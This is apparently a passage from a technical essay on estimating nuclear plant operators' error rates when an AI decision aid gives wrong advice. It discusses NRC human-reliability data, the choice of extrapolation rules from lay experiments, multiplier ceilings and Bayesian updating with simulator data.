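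The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised broader objections in March 2021. Furstenau (2021), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Human Reliability Methods*, replied for the staff and quoted the committee's view that the database "remains in rough condition, is difficult to parse". The committee also found no adequate basis for the strong assumptions that the three base factors matter much more than the rest and that analysts can add the effects of several factors. Furstenau defended the choice of base factors by appealing to signal detection theory and promised a fuller justification for adding effects. The NRC later paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the basis for the formula.

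One of the draft's own examples shows why the committee was worried about addition. Pilots read instrument dials in a centrifuge. In bright light, they misread 7% of the dials at both 2G and 4G, so the stronger acceleration had a multiplier of 1. When the dials were a thousand times dimmer, they misread 20% at 2G, a multiplier of 2.9. Adding or multiplying the two effects predicts a 20% error rate for dim dials at 4G, but the actual rate was 45%. An analyst could set *C* to 2.25 to match this result, but only because somebody had tested both conditions together. Similarly, separate lay experiments on wrong advice and time pressure cannot show how people handle wrong advice under time pressure.

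The draft warns that nobody had independently verified its data points and advises practitioners to check them before use. The NRC published the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January 2025 and a companion report, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), that July. An analyst should take values from the final version and treat the draft's figures as illustrations.

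### Wrong automated information in the NRC's data

The draft's table on the reliability of information includes a study of wrong automated advice. Pilots in a flight simulator had to deal with ice on the aircraft, under time pressure, with or without a display that reported on the icing. Xing and Chang describe the display as a decision aid. These are the shares of encounters that ended in early buffet (the shaking that warns of a stall) or in a stall:

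| Outcome | No aid | Aid right | Aid wrong | Multiplier, wrong against right | Multiplier, wrong against no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early buffet | 20.6% | 7.9% | 73.6% | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Stall | 30% | 18.1% | 89% | 4.9 | 3.0 |

Both sources describe the information as 30% inaccurate, so the 73.6% must apply to encounters in which it was wrong. If the other 70% of encounters had gone as well as they did with accurate information, the overall rate could not have exceeded about 36%.

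The experiment yields four multipliers, from 3.0 to 9.4, for the same pilots and the same faulty aid, and the right one to use depends on the question. The last column shows how much harm an AI's mistake does compared with having no AI, while the column before it compares results when the AI is wrong with results when it is right. Each multiplier applies only to its matching baseline, so multiplying the operators' unaided error rate by 9.4 would be a mistake.

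In the draft, however, staff recorded this study's absolute error rates instead of a multiplier, because the reliability of information is a base factor and the rates help set the base probability for people with unreliable information. The same table includes an experiment in which college students chose between two or four options. Their error rate rose from nearly zero to 40% or 60% as the information became less coherent. The NRC's procedure therefore uses absolute rates from other populations for the factor most relevant to wrong AI advice, and transferring absolute rates requires the strongest assumptions. Staff do adjust such figures before using them, and they warn in the draft against taking probabilities directly from the table.

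The table also includes six nuclear experts' estimates for licensed crews following emergency procedures. The experts judged that a crew would fail to consult another source 1.2% of the time if the main source was obviously wrong, and 32% of the time if the error was not obvious. That 27-fold difference is much larger than most measured differences between lay people and professionals. A lay experiment with obvious planted errors would therefore be a poor guide to how operators handle subtle ones, even if training made no difference.

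### A worked example

Suppose a lay experiment on yes-or-no questions finds that people are wrong 24% of the time without an AI and 36% of the time after wrong advice. Operators doing comparable work are wrong 2% of the time without an AI. All these numbers are illustrative. The estimate for operators who receive wrong advice depends on what the analyst assumes they have in common with lay participants:

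| What stays the same | Calculation | Operators' error rate after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 2% × 36/24 | 3% |
| Odds ratio | odds of 2/98, multiplied by 1.78 | 3.5% |
| Difference | 2% + 12 points | 14% |
| Share of right answers lost | 2% + 98% × 12/76 | 17.5% |
| Absolute rate | 36% | 36% |

All five rules fit the lay data perfectly, but their estimates of operator error differ by up to a factor of twelve. More lay participants would make the inputs more precise but wouldn't show which rule to use. If the experiment had 200 independent decisions in each condition, the 95% interval for the multiplier would run from about 1.1 to 2.0, putting the operators' error rate between 2.2% and 4.1%. That interval leaves out the uncertainty about which rule is right, so reporting it alone would imply great confidence in the multiplier rule.

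The case for each rule depends on why people accept wrong advice. If advice makes people check less carefully, and checking less leads them to make 50% more slips, the multiplier would be reasonable because skilled people would start with fewer slips. But some people may defer to a machine regardless of what they think. If lay participants lose 16% of their right answers this way and operators defer just as often, the fourth rule is correct, and the operators' skill barely protects them.

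The experiment on drivers and task complexity offers a rough check. The experienced drivers' true error rate on the complex task was 25%. The odds ratio predicts 19%, hardly better than the multiplier, while the share of right answers lost predicts 24%, the closest of the five. But this is only one experiment, and it involved no AI advice, so it is hardly enough to recommend the rule.

The operators' unaided error rate of 2% should also describe the cases that the AI gets wrong. Even before seeing advice, the prostate radiologists erred 2.3 times as often on those cases as on the others. If the operators' 2% came from ordinary cases and the same ratio applied, their unaided error rate on the AI's mistakes would be about 4.6%. The multiplier would then give 7% instead of 3%.

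Even the lay error rate of 36% is not a safe upper limit for operators. Almost all the pilots in the engine-fire simulation shut down a healthy engine, and seven of the ten nuclear crews did not act when their level indicators were wrong. With only ten crews, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but nearly all of that range is above the lay rate.

### The ceiling on multipliers

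The multiplier gives the lowest estimate in the example partly because the lay participants were often wrong even without advice. Their unaided error rate was 24%, so their multiplier could not exceed 4.2. Even if they had all accepted every piece of wrong advice, this method would put the operators' error rate at only 8.3%. The table shows how the limit changes with the lay participants' unaided error rate, keeping the operators' at 2%.

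| Lay error rate without the AI | Largest possible multiplier | Largest possible estimate for operators |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 20% |
| 24% | 4.2 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 4% |

Harder tasks therefore produce lower estimates of operator error, for reasons unrelated to the operators. If lay people do no better than chance on a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, the estimate for these operators cannot exceed 4%.

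The icing study may show the same effect in real data. Early buffet occurred at a rate of 7.9% when the aid was right and 9.4 times that rate when it was wrong. The stall rate was 18.1% when the aid was right and 4.9 times as high when it was wrong. It could not have risen 9.4-fold, because that would have put it at 170%.

Odds ratios have no such limit. For the same comparisons, they are 33 and 37, which suggests that the aid's mistakes did about equal harm on both measures. But compared with no aid, the odds ratios are 11 and 19, so changing the scale does not always make an effect constant. It would not have fixed the worked example either, where the odds ratio gives 3.5%, hardly more than the multiplier does.

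The opposite problem arises when a multiplier from a study with a low baseline is applied to a high baseline. The NRC's combining formula can then give a result above 100%. If an analyst started with the experts' 32% and applied factors with a combined multiplier of 4, the formula would give 128%. The multipliers work best for rare errors, and acceptance of wrong AI advice may not be rare.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

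Multiplying the estimated rate at which operators accept wrong advice by the AI's error rate gives the share of all cases in which they accept an AI mistake. Lay experiments often use an AI that is wrong about 30% of the time, while a deployed system might be wrong 0.5% of the time.

| Operators' error rate after wrong advice | Contribution if the AI errs in 30% of cases | Contribution if the AI errs in 0.5% of cases | Accepted errors per 10,000 cases, at 0.5% |
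|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9% | 0.015% | 1.5 |
| 14% | 4.2% | 0.07% | 7 |
| 36% | 10.8% | 0.18% | 18 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.5% | 50 |

Every contribution falls by a factor of 60 if operators stay equally alert when mistakes become rare, but the prevalence effect makes that doubtful. If operators missed the AI's rare errors 2.5 times as often, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, a miss rate of 14% would become 35%. The contribution would then be 0.175% instead of 0.07%, a 24-fold improvement instead of a 60-fold one.

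In this example, lost vigilance cannot cancel the whole benefit of the more accurate AI. Even operators who accepted all its advice would let through errors in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the less accurate AI on the most favourable estimate. This upper limit does not depend on lay data, so if a plant could tolerate 50 accepted errors in 10,000 cases, its analyst would not have to estimate over-reliance.

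However, the limit holds only if the 0.5% error rate applies to the situations being modelled. Suppose an AI is wrong in 0.1% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, which make up 1% of all cases. Its overall error rate is still about 0.5%, but a risk model of a reactor accident concerns the unusual cases, so the analyst should use 40%. If operators accept 14% of wrong advice, they would follow a mistake in 5.6% of those cases, 80 times the figure in the table. Operators would also have less experience of such situations and less chance of noticing that the advice was wrong.

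In routine work, the AI is more accurate, so the cases in which it is right matter more. If operators wrongly reject or misapply good advice 1% of the time, this adds almost 1 percentage point to the overall error rate, compared with 0.07 points from accepting the AI's mistakes. Making operators more suspicious could therefore do more harm than good, unless accepting an AI error is much more serious than rejecting good advice.

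### What analysts should use lay data for

The most cautious way to use lay data is to take only the direction of an effect. This rests on the weakest assumption, though even the direction sometimes reversed, as it did for Dutch civil servants and for people who felt expert about money. Knowing the direction helps an analyst decide which conditions to test with operators or which of two displays to try first, but a risk model needs a number. For factors that seem to harm performance but have no usable error rates, Xing and colleagues assign a multiplier of 1.1 or 1.2. Applied to wrong advice, these multipliers would raise the operators' 2% to at most 2.4%. In the icing study, a wrong aid at least tripled the pilots' failures, so assigning a small multiplier to an unmeasured effect can wrongly imply that the effect is small.

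Others would use lay multipliers with wide bounds. Xing and colleagues come close to this position, holding that data from another field are better than none. For practicality, they rank laboratory experiments above the judgement of nuclear experts but below operating and simulator data. The bounds have to cover the choice of rule as well as sampling error. In the worked example, that means at least 3% to 36%, with some allowance for rates above the lay figure. Such a range can still be useful. If the plant can tolerate ten accepted errors in 10,000 cases and the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, operators must accept no more than 20% of its mistakes. Four of the five rules give a rate below that limit and one gives a rate above it, so the analyst knows that the operators' true rate could affect whether the plant stays within its tolerance, and that lay data cannot settle whether it does.

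The strictest position is to exclude lay data altogether. Xing and colleagues allow this where better evidence exists. They say that for a well-trained crew following emergency procedures, an analyst may use only data from operators' simulator training and leave out experiments with college students. That is sensible for reading a gauge or closing a valve, for which there are thousands of observations. There is much less data on AI advice, so an analyst who excludes lay results will probably have to ask experts instead.

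Expert judgement has weaknesses of its own. According to Furstenau, the experts in an NRC exercise on emergency equipment were unable or unwilling to give full probability distributions, and supplied only a most likely value and upper and lower bounds. The advisory committee said the method staff used to combine these estimates was wrong. Excluding lay data on principle would also mean ignoring the few experiments in which researchers know exactly when the advice was wrong.

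The committee advised combining judgement with data by starting with a provisional estimate and updating it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. This suits lay data well, provided the starting estimate carries little weight. Suppose an analyst starts from the lay result of 14% and treats it as worth five observed decisions. Operators then receive 60 pieces of wrong advice in a simulator and accept three. The updated estimate is (0.7 + 3) / (5 + 60), or 5.7%, close to the operators' observed rate of 5%. If the analyst had treated the lay result as worth 200 decisions because the experiment was large, the estimate would still be 11.9%. The size of the lay experiment should not determine this weight, because a larger sample only makes the estimate for lay people more precise.

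Even that small test would be more informative than the choice among the five rules. If the 60 decisions were independent, three acceptances would put the operators' true acceptance rate below about 12% with 95% confidence, which is under the plant's limit of 20%. The main remaining doubt would be whether operators stay as alert when the AI is wrong once in 200 cases as they did in a simulator session where it was often wrong.
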